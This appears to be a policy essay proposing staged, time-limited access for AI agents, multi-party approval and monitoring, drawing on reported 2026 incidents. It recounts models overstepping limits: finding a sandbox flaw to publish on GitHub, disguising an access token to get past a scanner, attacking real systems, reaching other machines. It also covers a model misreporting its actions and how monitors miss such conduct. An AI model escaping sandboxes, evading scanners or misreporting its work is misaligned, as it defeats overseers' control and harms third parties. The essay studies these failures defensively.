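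GPT-2's stages began at release, and the model could only write text. An agent can do harm earlier, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that pre-release tests come too late to catch that harm. In July 2026, OpenAI reported two serious incidents within a week, both involving model versions it had never released to the public, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Steven Adler told Transformer it was as if a new aircraft had crashed on a test flight and hit people who weren't even passengers. An agent's stages should therefore start when the model gets its first tool.

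### A ladder of six stages

The ladder below combines measures that OpenAI and Anthropic took after the 2026 incidents with the design principles of 1975. It is not any developer's policy. The time limits are suggestions, and no experiment supports one figure over another.

| Stage | Permissions | Evidence needed to enter | Expires | Moves back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No network** | Run code and edit files in a sandbox, with no package store, credentials or contact with other agents | Engineers have tested every way out of the sandbox and checked that the tasks have offline solutions | After 30 days, or when anyone changes the sandbox | The agent affects anything outside the sandbox; it then loses its tools |
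| **Offline web** | Search saved pages, use simulated sites and install stored packages | The agent has kept within its limits on long, hard and impossible tasks; the store has no outside connection | After 30 days, or when anyone changes the store | The agent looks for a way out or leaves messages for other agents |
| **Read-only access to listed sites** | Fetch pages from named sites, with no forms, logins or uploads | The task needs live pages; the agent has behaved well in replays of real work; attacks on the page-fetching service have found no open route | When the task ends, or after 7 days | The agent tries to reach another site or hides data in a page request |
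| **Monitored internal use** | Work for named staff on chosen systems with temporary credentials; a person approves anything it publishes | A safety review has examined the record so far; monitors have caught violations that testers planted | After 30 days or a set number of sessions | The agent works around a restriction, or the monitors stop working |
| **Limited outside users** | Work for selected customers, with limits on spending and data | Internal use has produced a measured failure rate; outside assessors have examined it | After 90 days | An outsider suffers harm, or failures exceed the internal rate |
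| **General release** | Work for anyone through the developer's servers, with network access off until the user turns it on | The limited release supports a low failure rate; the developer has shown that it can withdraw access quickly | After a year, or when the developer adds a tool | A serious incident occurs, or a new kind of failure appears |

The agent that draws charts would start with the charting library already installed. With access to the offline web, it could search saved documentation for help with an error. If someone needed a chart of today's exchange rates, it could read the rates from one listed site. It would have to reach the internal-use stage before it could add its script to the team's repository.

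Each grant has a time limit because people forget to withdraw access. If nobody renews a grant, the agent drops to the stage below, following the same reasoning as fail-safe defaults. At stages above the offline web, every grant should also end when the developer trains the model further, because the evidence came from an earlier version. Moving an agent back should take less evidence than moving it up, because a mistaken promotion can harm people who never agreed to the test, while a mistaken demotion delays some work.

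Some agents don't need every stage. A coding agent can be useful to staff without live web access, and it has fewer ways to leak the private code it reads if that access is withheld. The developer should withhold live web access during internal use unless the job requires it.

Some of the evidence for widening access also becomes available only after an earlier stage of access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an example from Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Apollo is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess claims that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A developer can investigate the claims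 about training, tests and detection while the model is offline. The claim about internal use requires a record of that use, so it can support a release to customers but can't justify the earlier decision to give staff the model.

### OpenAI's three phases

OpenAI's account of 18 November describes fewer steps. A model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. As access widens, sandboxing offers less protection, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

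This makes the review before internal deployment the hardest to get right. At that point OpenAI begins to rely on the model's own good behaviour, which it has seen only in isolation. The company also measures what it calls monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. A model with a low score should stay in research even if it has behaved well there, since the developer would be less likely to notice if its behaviour changed.

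The step up is also large, because a model can go straight from the offline web to the live internet and the company's own systems. The ladder's read-only stage would let the developer watch an agent on the real web before it holds credentials or can change anything there. However, the service that fetches the pages is another connected system that a capable agent could attack. If a model is rated Critical in cybersecurity, the developer may do better to skip the read-only stage and move the model to internal use without web access.

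### The long-horizon model

Limited internal use has already exposed problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on one task for a very long time. OpenAI had announced in May that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff then used it under monitoring.

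One task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. To follow the contest's instructions, the model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and published its work. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked the submission.

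In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, so the model disguised the token. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that individual actions can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. The company had found that its models were more likely to forget instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has examined it, and it gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

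OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

The pause and the repairs are good evidence for limited internal use, but the case for restoring access was fairly weak because the replays covered only known problems and couldn't recreate them exactly. One of the "low-severity" actions also deserves a harsher judgement. When something the model had been using disappeared, it began connecting to its owner's other machines and tried to reach other employees' machines, without a good reason. On the ladder, this would have sent the model back to an offline stage.

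The GitHub submission also shows that withdrawing access doesn't necessarily undo what an agent has done with it. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. This did no great harm because the model had published a useful training method, but it could as easily have published someone's private data.

OpenAI noticed these failures because people and monitors were watching. OpenAI says its monitoring at the time focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and didn't cover all other runs in which a model used tools. Developers shouldn't assume that an evaluation is safer than internal use just because no employee is relying on the result.

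### Restarts and restricted releases

In response to the July breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in the research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. Fairly soon it restored a more limited and secure way to run code. It then reviewed each training, testing or research job to decide whether it could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

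Deciding access by workload is better than deciding it by model. A model that writes summaries offline poses very different risks from the same model attempting to break into a test server, and a single decision covering both would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. Deciding by workload is slow, though, and OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. Starting small is a sensible way to gather evidence, but it didn't prevent the escape of 20 September. According to IT之家, OpenAI then halted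 training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI tightened access to Astra before releasing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), once OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical rating in August, it slowed the model's development, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned more testing. On 3 September, OpenAI began giving GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised access for paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

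These limits mainly control who can ask Astra to do what. They help more against a customer who wants to attack someone than against an agent that goes too far on a harmless task. A limited release that lasts only days also leaves little time for uncommon failures to appear. The ladder's 90 days would give a developer more evidence before it opened the model to everyone.

OpenAI wrote in its November account that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If that report is right, OpenAI held the model back for the kind of failure that should stop an agent from gaining access. It gave up a planned October release to do so, which suggests that it took the tests seriously.

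### How many clean runs a gate needs

A model that fails a test should not advance, but it is harder to decide how many successes are enough. The July review of Claude's security exercises offers a rate to compare with. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude broke into or harmed real systems, out of 141,006 that it examined, or about one in 23,500. (This leaves out the run found in August, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

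Suppose that an agent does something seriously harmful with probability *p* in each run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the developer would probably have seen at least one harmful run.

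| Clean, independent runs | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 70,500 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 705,000 | 1 in 235,000 |

A developer who wants to show that a new agent causes harm at a tenth of Anthropic's rate therefore needs about 705,000 runs with no harmful ones. If one run is harmful, the total needed rises to about 1.1 million. If the developer retrains the model to remove the fault, the count should restart from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different model.

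Such numbers are large but not absurd. Anthropic reports that each run in its incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At ten hours per run, 10,000 agents working in parallel would finish 705,000 runs in about a month.

The more serious problem is that the runs may not be independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company, and all six resulted from one misunderstanding. The number of attacks depended both on how Claude behaved and on how many exercises had the wrong settings. Another hundred thousand runs in correctly sealed environments would have produced no attacks, but also no evidence about what would happen in the next faulty one.

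A standard adjustment gives an idea of the loss. If *m* runs share each configuration, the effective number of independent runs is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how strongly runs with the same configuration tend to fail together, from 0 if their outcomes are independent to 1 if they all fail or all succeed. Suppose the 705,000 runs use 50 configurations, with 14,100 runs in each. If *ρ* is only 0.01, they provide as much evidence as about 5,000 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from one in 235,000 to about one in 1,700. If *ρ* is 1, they provide only as much evidence as 50 independent runs, and the upper bound is about 6%.

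Testing more configurations is therefore more useful than repeating runs in the same ones. An engineer can also check directly whether a sandbox can reach the internet, which is much faster than waiting for an agent to find out.

Anthropic's rate is also weak because it averages over many runs that gave Claude little reason to attack anything real. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured exercise, the rate for the newer Claude models was about 30%, which very few runs are needed to detect. If a repaired model caused no harm in 300 varied versions of the exercise, its rate in those conditions would probably be below 1%. Requiring those 300 runs before the read-only stage is far more practical than requiring 705,000 ordinary runs, provided that the model behaves the same way in tests as outside them.

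### When a model recognises a test

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most tests before release provide limited evidence about how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, don't represent ordinary work, and are generally recognisable as tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified traditional evaluations as evaluations almost 100% of the time, and real conversations as evaluations only 5.4% of the time.

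A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can make offline results look too good or too bad, and a developer can't correct for this with a fixed safety margin. The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, and will behave worse once it is online. Claude Mythos 5 instead mistook the real internet for a simulation. During the incident, it clearly judged the evidence to come from real systems only about 1% of the time. When Anthropic later showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

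Short tests can also mislead, because an agent that obeys a new instruction in a ten-minute test may no longer follow it after ten hours. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with a reminder to leave other systems alone. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

OpenAI makes offline tests more like real work by taking a past conversation, removing the older model's reply, and having the new model write its own. Automated graders then check the new reply for bad behaviour. GPT-5.2 classified these replays as evaluations 5.1% of the time, almost the same rate as for real conversations. The method's predictions of how often models would misbehave after release were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

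Agents are harder to replay because repeating their actions would affect live systems. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code repository and a record of earlier tool calls. It used 120,000 records of its staff working with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave as an internal coding agent. A model used to distinguish the simulated runs from real ones did about as well as chance.

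This is probably the best evidence available before an agent goes online, and the ladder requires it for read-only access. But the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The replayed tasks also come from people who were using an older model, and people may give a more capable model different tasks. The model that invents the responses had read-only connections to other systems. It reads whatever the agent writes, so the developer has to protect it like any other shared service.

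Even the best replays leave some doubt, but supporters of gradual access say that small grants of access can resolve it. A few staff use the agent on limited work while the developer watches. If something goes wrong, the developer withdraws the access and learns from the failure. OpenAI makes this argument by citing the long-horizon model, whose behaviour its existing tests had not captured.

Granting access in stages works best when each grant limits the possible damage as well as the number of users. Mythos 5 was a single agent, but its package reached 15 real systems. If an agent might do lasting damage in its first bad session, even a small trial is a risky way to find out, and the developer should keep the agent on the offline web for longer.

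A developer can use the results of one trial to set the size of the next. After *n* clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so another *k* sessions could produce up to about 3*k*/*n* failures on average. After 3,000 clean sessions, for example, another 1,000 could produce up to about one failure on average, and another 3,000 up to about three. This assumes that the new sessions resemble the old ones, which is least likely just after an agent has moved up a stage, so the developer should begin each stage with far fewer sessions than the formula allows.

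A developer may also learn the wrong lesson from a failure. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the long-horizon model but doubts that monitoring can contain a model that keeps trying to escape and getting better at it. He argues that gradual use can work if it helps the developer find the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb".

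OpenAI's new monitor catches the behaviour, and the training to remember instructions addresses one of its causes. Replaying the incidents that prompted a repair can't show which part of it was responsible for the improvement, because a patch that fixed only those incidents would pass too. A better test is to set some incidents aside, make the repair without them, and then test the model on them. Anthropic has measured biased reasoning on tests it kept separate in this way. An agent that has been moved back a stage should have to pass such a test before it moves up again.

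## Requiring several parties to agree

The team that trained an agent knows it best but has the most to gain from wider access, so a default-off policy requires other people or organisations to agree that the agent has passed such a test. How much protection they add depends on the rule for combining their votes and on whether they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Three approval rules

Two-person control requires two authorised people to act together. A *k*-of-*n* rule grants a request when at least *k* of *n* named reviewers approve. If every reviewer has a veto, one refusal blocks the request, which is the same as requiring all *n* to approve.

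American nuclear forces rely on two-person control, which Saltzer and Schroeder gave as an example of a lock with two keys. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. US rules also require each person to know the job well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other, so someone who doesn't understand the request can't serve as the second person.

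Extra checks can all fail at once. In August 2007, the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, on missiles that the crews believed were unarmed. Several crews should have checked the missiles before take-off, but none did so properly. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, and the warheads were under the other.

Software can take the place of the separated keys in controlling an agent's access. The system that grants access should reject a second approval from the same account or from anyone on the requesting team. Each approval should apply to one exact request, so that adding a website to the list cancels the earlier approvals. Changing the approvers should require the same approvals as the access itself. Otherwise somebody could get around the rule indirectly, like O'Hara with file X.

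### How often each rule goes wrong

Suppose that three reviewers judge every request independently. Each approves 20% of bad requests, meaning those that would lead to serious harm, and rejects 10% of good ones. Under a two-of-three rule, a bad request passes if exactly two reviewers miss the problem or if all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The 3 is the number of possible pairs of reviewers. If any one reviewer can veto a request, a bad request gets through only when all three miss the problem, which happens in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. But a good request then needs all three to approve it, which happens in only 0.9³, or 72.9%, of cases.

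| Rule | Bad requests that pass | Good requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two reviewers | 4% | 19% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three, each with a veto | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Giving each approver a veto lets through one-thirteenth as many bad requests as two-of-three approval, but blocks almost ten times as many good ones. If one request in ten is bad, vetoes are better when granting a bad request does more than about 23 times as much harm as blocking a good one. If one in 100 is bad, the harm has to be about 250 times as great. Two-of-three approval may well be enough for an offline stage, where staff can throw the sandbox away. But a break-in at another company could easily do 250 times as much harm as delaying one experiment by a week.

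Both rules are weaker if a team can keep reapplying. A bad request that gets ten fresh, independent reviews has about a 67% chance of passing at least once under the two-of-three rule, and about an 8% chance under the veto rule. A refused request should therefore go back to the same reviewers, with an explanation of what has changed.

The bigger problem, as with network barriers, is a failure that they share. Suppose that 10% of bad requests contain a danger that none of the three can see, such as an unknown flaw in the package store. All of those pass. If the reviewers judge the other 90% as before, the share of bad requests that get through three vetoes is

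0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107

That is 10.7% instead of 0.8%, so the blind spot makes three vetoes slightly worse than two-of-three approval by independent reviewers. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would reduce the 10.7% only to about 10.1%, and would raise the share of good requests blocked to 34.4%. Replacing one of the three with someone without the blind spot would reduce the 10.7% to about 2.7% without blocking any more good requests.

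These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because a developer rarely learns what a refused agent would have done. The developer could occasionally submit a safety case with a deliberate flaw and see which reviewers notice it. This would measure how often reviewers miss flaws, but only the kinds that someone has already thought of.

### A request under OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 give senior reviewers individual vetoes over reinforcement-learning runs on its most capable models, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

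Suppose a team wants to continue a run after adding a new search service to the offline web. It first writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. To support the containment claim, the team might show that agents attacked the new service and found no way out. Someone else then writes a dissent report, after looking for holes in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The dissenter might object that the attacking agents used an older model than the one in training. The team has to respond, perhaps by repeating the attack with a checkpoint of the new model.

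The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can stop the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that veto power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

The dissent report may do more good than the vetoes, because it gives the reviewers an argument from someone whose job was to find fault. The report resembles a risk case, an older idea that focuses on what could go wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence examined and rejected risk cases. However, the original proposal was to replace safety cases with risk cases, so the rejection is weak evidence against using both.

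Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They mainly complain that AI researchers tend to treat the safety case as a justification for releasing a finished system. In industries such as aerospace, engineers develop the safety case from the start of the design and change what they build in response to it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's guidelines follow that approach by requiring the case before training continues. But a team with thousands of processors idle until its run is approved still has a strong incentive to write whatever reviewers will accept.

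The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors should get enough access to check its claims, but the guidelines give neither a vote. The *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the company's nonprofit parent kept full control of safety and security decisions. If so, the committee could presumably stop a run, but it would have to intervene on its own initiative because runs don't need its approval.

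Some of this is already practice. 卜 reports that OpenAI was putting the guidelines into effect in September, and on 18 November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases. It has also agreed to show safety-case documents to an outside assessor, which suggests such documents exist. Other parts are less firm. In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. In November, it wrote that decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which does not make either step compulsory.

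The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express. The dissent report and the vetoes therefore don't automatically apply when a model moves into internal deployment. The vetoes would be most valuable at that point, because staff may then connect the model to the live internet for the first time. It would be sensible to add the dissent report and the vetoes to the safety review that OpenAI already requires for that move.

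### What the reviewers have in common

OpenAI's reviewers all start from the same evidence, a safety case written by the team that wants their approval. If the team's records leave something out, three reviewers are as likely to miss it as one. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed the January break-in for this reason, and Anthropic found the missing transcripts only while collecting material to share with METR. Approvers should be able to sample the logs themselves, as well as read what the team has selected.

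The reviewers also have the same employer. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an article in the little-known newsletter aidatumpoint, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups before July 2026 under a vice-president who reports to the chief research officer. If that is still the structure, two of the three people with vetoes could share a superior, whose decision could influence both.

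Deadlines put pressure on everyone in that chain. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries New York Times reporting, describes how two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face breach, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously but recognised a need to move faster. The two employees could only advise, but if they had held a veto over the tests, the executives would have had to persuade them.

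OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. This is good evidence that internal review can be useful even when the reviewers and developers share an employer. But the cancellation came after two months of public scandal, when approving a bad model would have been unusually embarrassing.

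A reviewer may also worry about being fired. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the breach. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, and their warning that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI rejects this account. It said in a statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but a reviewer has a reason to approve a request if the people who want it approved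 can also dismiss the reviewer.

Financial stakes are harder to remove. Many employees of AI companies own shares whose value depends partly on the next release. OpenAI's guidelines counter this incentive by making safety part of performance reviews and holding the senior leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case. These measures are worthwhile, but an employee with a large shareholding would probably gain more from a successful launch than from a good performance review.

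### Can an AI system be one of the parties?

An AI reviewer could read every log and answer within minutes, but Anthropic's tests suggest that giving it one of the votes would be unwise, because it may repeat the mistakes of the agent it is checking. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on transcripts of its own incidents. They caught every incident except the attack by Claude Mythos 5, where the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated led the monitor to treat it as simulated too.

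Claude Code's automated reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But AI reviewers can make mistakes too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, as saying that AI analysts' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

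Two copies of one model shouldn't count as two reviewers, since they will tend to make the same mistakes. A model from another developer would be more independent, although the two models may have learned from much the same text. For now, an AI reviewer shouldn't count towards the approvals a grant needs. It can still search the logs and suggest questions for the human reviewers. It can also be allowed to stop an agent, but not to restart one.

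### Outside assessors

Assessors from other organisations may not care when the next model comes out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its November agreements with four such organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published the terms of their own agreements in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. thezvi reproduces parts of all four agreements.

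Anthropic had already signed an eight-week agreement with METR to investigate its four security incidents, and the two can extend it. Anthropic later announced a wider arrangement giving METR's staff what it calls "employee-like access", according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
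| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | It must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not pre-approved |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
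| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety-case documents | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
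| **METR at Anthropic** | The four security incidents at first, with wider access later | Transcripts and staff at first; later also offices, hardware and internal tools | Staff may not share some kinds of information, such as model architectures |

Apollo's right to publish is fairly strong. It will write two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But it can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

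That last right is valuable because an assessor who must leave something out can at least tell readers that the report is incomplete. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from an earlier pilot, according to Hindustan Times.

Transluce's restriction on internal models is a more serious problem for an access policy. Those models can have access to the developer's own systems before the public knows the models exist, so the public would learn least about the stage where outside scrutiny is hardest to replace.

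Goodfire is the least like an independent approver. It will help OpenAI find and fix problems in its training runs, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its research could still be very useful to the approvers, but a company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

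None of these arrangements appears to let an assessor block a grant, as the holder of one of Saltzer and Schroeder's keys could. Their published terms cover what assessors may examine and report. An assessor who finds a dangerous flaw can warn the developer and may later be able to tell the public, but the developer decides whether the agent keeps its access.

### Altman's pledge

OpenAI's critics mostly object that the assessors can't see enough. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too.

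The November agreements are temporary, and each covers a limited subject. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She argues that employees help outsiders find what they missed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of an assessor's team. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

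OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and they have a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement it signed in September. The agreements may well satisfy that accord.

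But they don't satisfy Altman's pledge. An employee wouldn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer, although it also withholds some secrets. None of OpenAI's four assessments addresses whether the company follows its own safety rules, and thezvi considers checking this a primary job of an embedded evaluator.

Outside assessors with full employee-like access would be better informed than today's assessors, but they would still depend on the developer to act. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring presumably had that access, and it didn't help them.

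### Several to grant, one to stop

Moving an agent back a stage should take less evidence and fewer people than moving it up. One option is to require several parties to agree to grant access, but only one to stop it.

For a grant within the offline stages, approval from two of three reviewers outside the team would usually be enough. A grant that reaches live systems should need approval from a safety lead who doesn't report to the head of research, the engineer responsible for those systems, and an outside assessor whose pay doesn't depend on the decision. The engineer is the most likely to know about a forgotten connection. A release to customers should also need the board committee's approval.

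An outside assessor who has voted to approve a grant may be reluctant to admit later that it was a mistake, so a different organisation should investigate if something goes wrong. The other approvers also shouldn't assume that the assessor has found everything. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that no small team, however skilled, can find all the capabilities or risks that internet users will find after a model's release. The assessor's approval is better evidence that the developer hasn't hidden an obvious problem than that no problem exists.

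Any approver or the engineer on call should be able to stop an agent. Stopping it would remove its network connections and tools but keep its logs. Restarting it would count as a new grant and need the same approvals.

On 27 June, before the Hugging Face breach, the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. If the rules had let any one person stop a run, a single worried responder could have stopped it anyway. But they might not have, because the staff did not understand what they were seeing.

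The restart on 7 July, a day before agents got out again, is a clearer case. If it had needed all three approvals, somebody might have asked why the store still had an internet connection. But the agents used a flaw nobody knew about, so the approvers could easily have missed it too and agreed to restart.

The most obvious drawback of the proposal is delay. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of answering within a day, at least two of the three will have answered by then about 90% of the time, but all three only about 51% of the time. To reduce delay, the developer can name a trained deputy for each reviewer, and reviewers can start reading while the team is still gathering evidence. Silence should never count as approval, even when waiting is inconvenient, because a connection could then be opened during a busy week without anyone having examined it.

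Sharing a decision among several people can also make each of them less careful. Three reviewers who each miss 58% of bad requests are barely better than one who misses 20%. To keep reviewers from relying on one another, the developer could give each a different question, such as whether the sandbox is secure or whether the task needs live access. Each should write down an answer before seeing the others'. The head of the requesting team should remain responsible for the result, as OpenAI's guidelines provide, so that people can't use the three approvals as an excuse.

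A stop that needs only one person will sometimes be a false alarm. If 20 people can stop a run and each stops it needlessly once in 100 weeks, there will be at least one needless stop in about 18% of weeks. That is tolerable if the approvers have to meet within a day to consider a restart, but probably not if a restart takes a month. Staff also learn to hesitate before stopping anything when restarts are slow, so the developer should never punish a false alarm made in good faith.

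A reviewer could also use a veto to settle a quarrel, protect a rival project or bargain for something else. Reviewers should have to give a written reason for a veto that addresses a particular claim in the safety case, so the team knows what evidence would change the answer. If the team thinks a veto is unreasonable, it could appeal to the board committee. The committee should be able to overrule a reviewer only if all the other reviewers support the grant, and it should say publicly when it does so.

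The appeal to the developer's board weakens the veto, and an outside assessor might fairly object that it gives the board the last word. But without an appeal, a single unreasonable reviewer could block a project indefinitely, and the developer would soon look for a way to replace that person. Replacing a reviewer is the easiest way to defeat a veto, so the requesting team's managers should have no say in who holds a veto, and the reviewers should stay the same while a request is open.

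## Monitoring agents and withdrawing access

Even reviewers whom nobody can replace will sometimes approve the wrong grant, because their evidence dates from before the agent had the access. The developer then has to notice the mistake and withdraw the access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the two assumptions behind OpenAI's safety case for the training run in which an agent escaped in September 2026. One was that the model could not reach the live internet, and the other was that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false. Monitoring did detect the agent, but the agent kept running for more than two and a half hours afterwards.

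Withdrawing access takes several steps. Suppose the agent that draws charts has a token for one repository and begins searching the team's files for passwords. A monitor detects the search and sends an alert, and a person on call judges whether the agent is breaking a rule. That person, or a program, pauses the agent, which stops it from acting but preserves its logs. An engineer cancels its token and any passwords it may have found. The approvers consider a restart only after investigators have worked out what the agent reached and told anyone affected.

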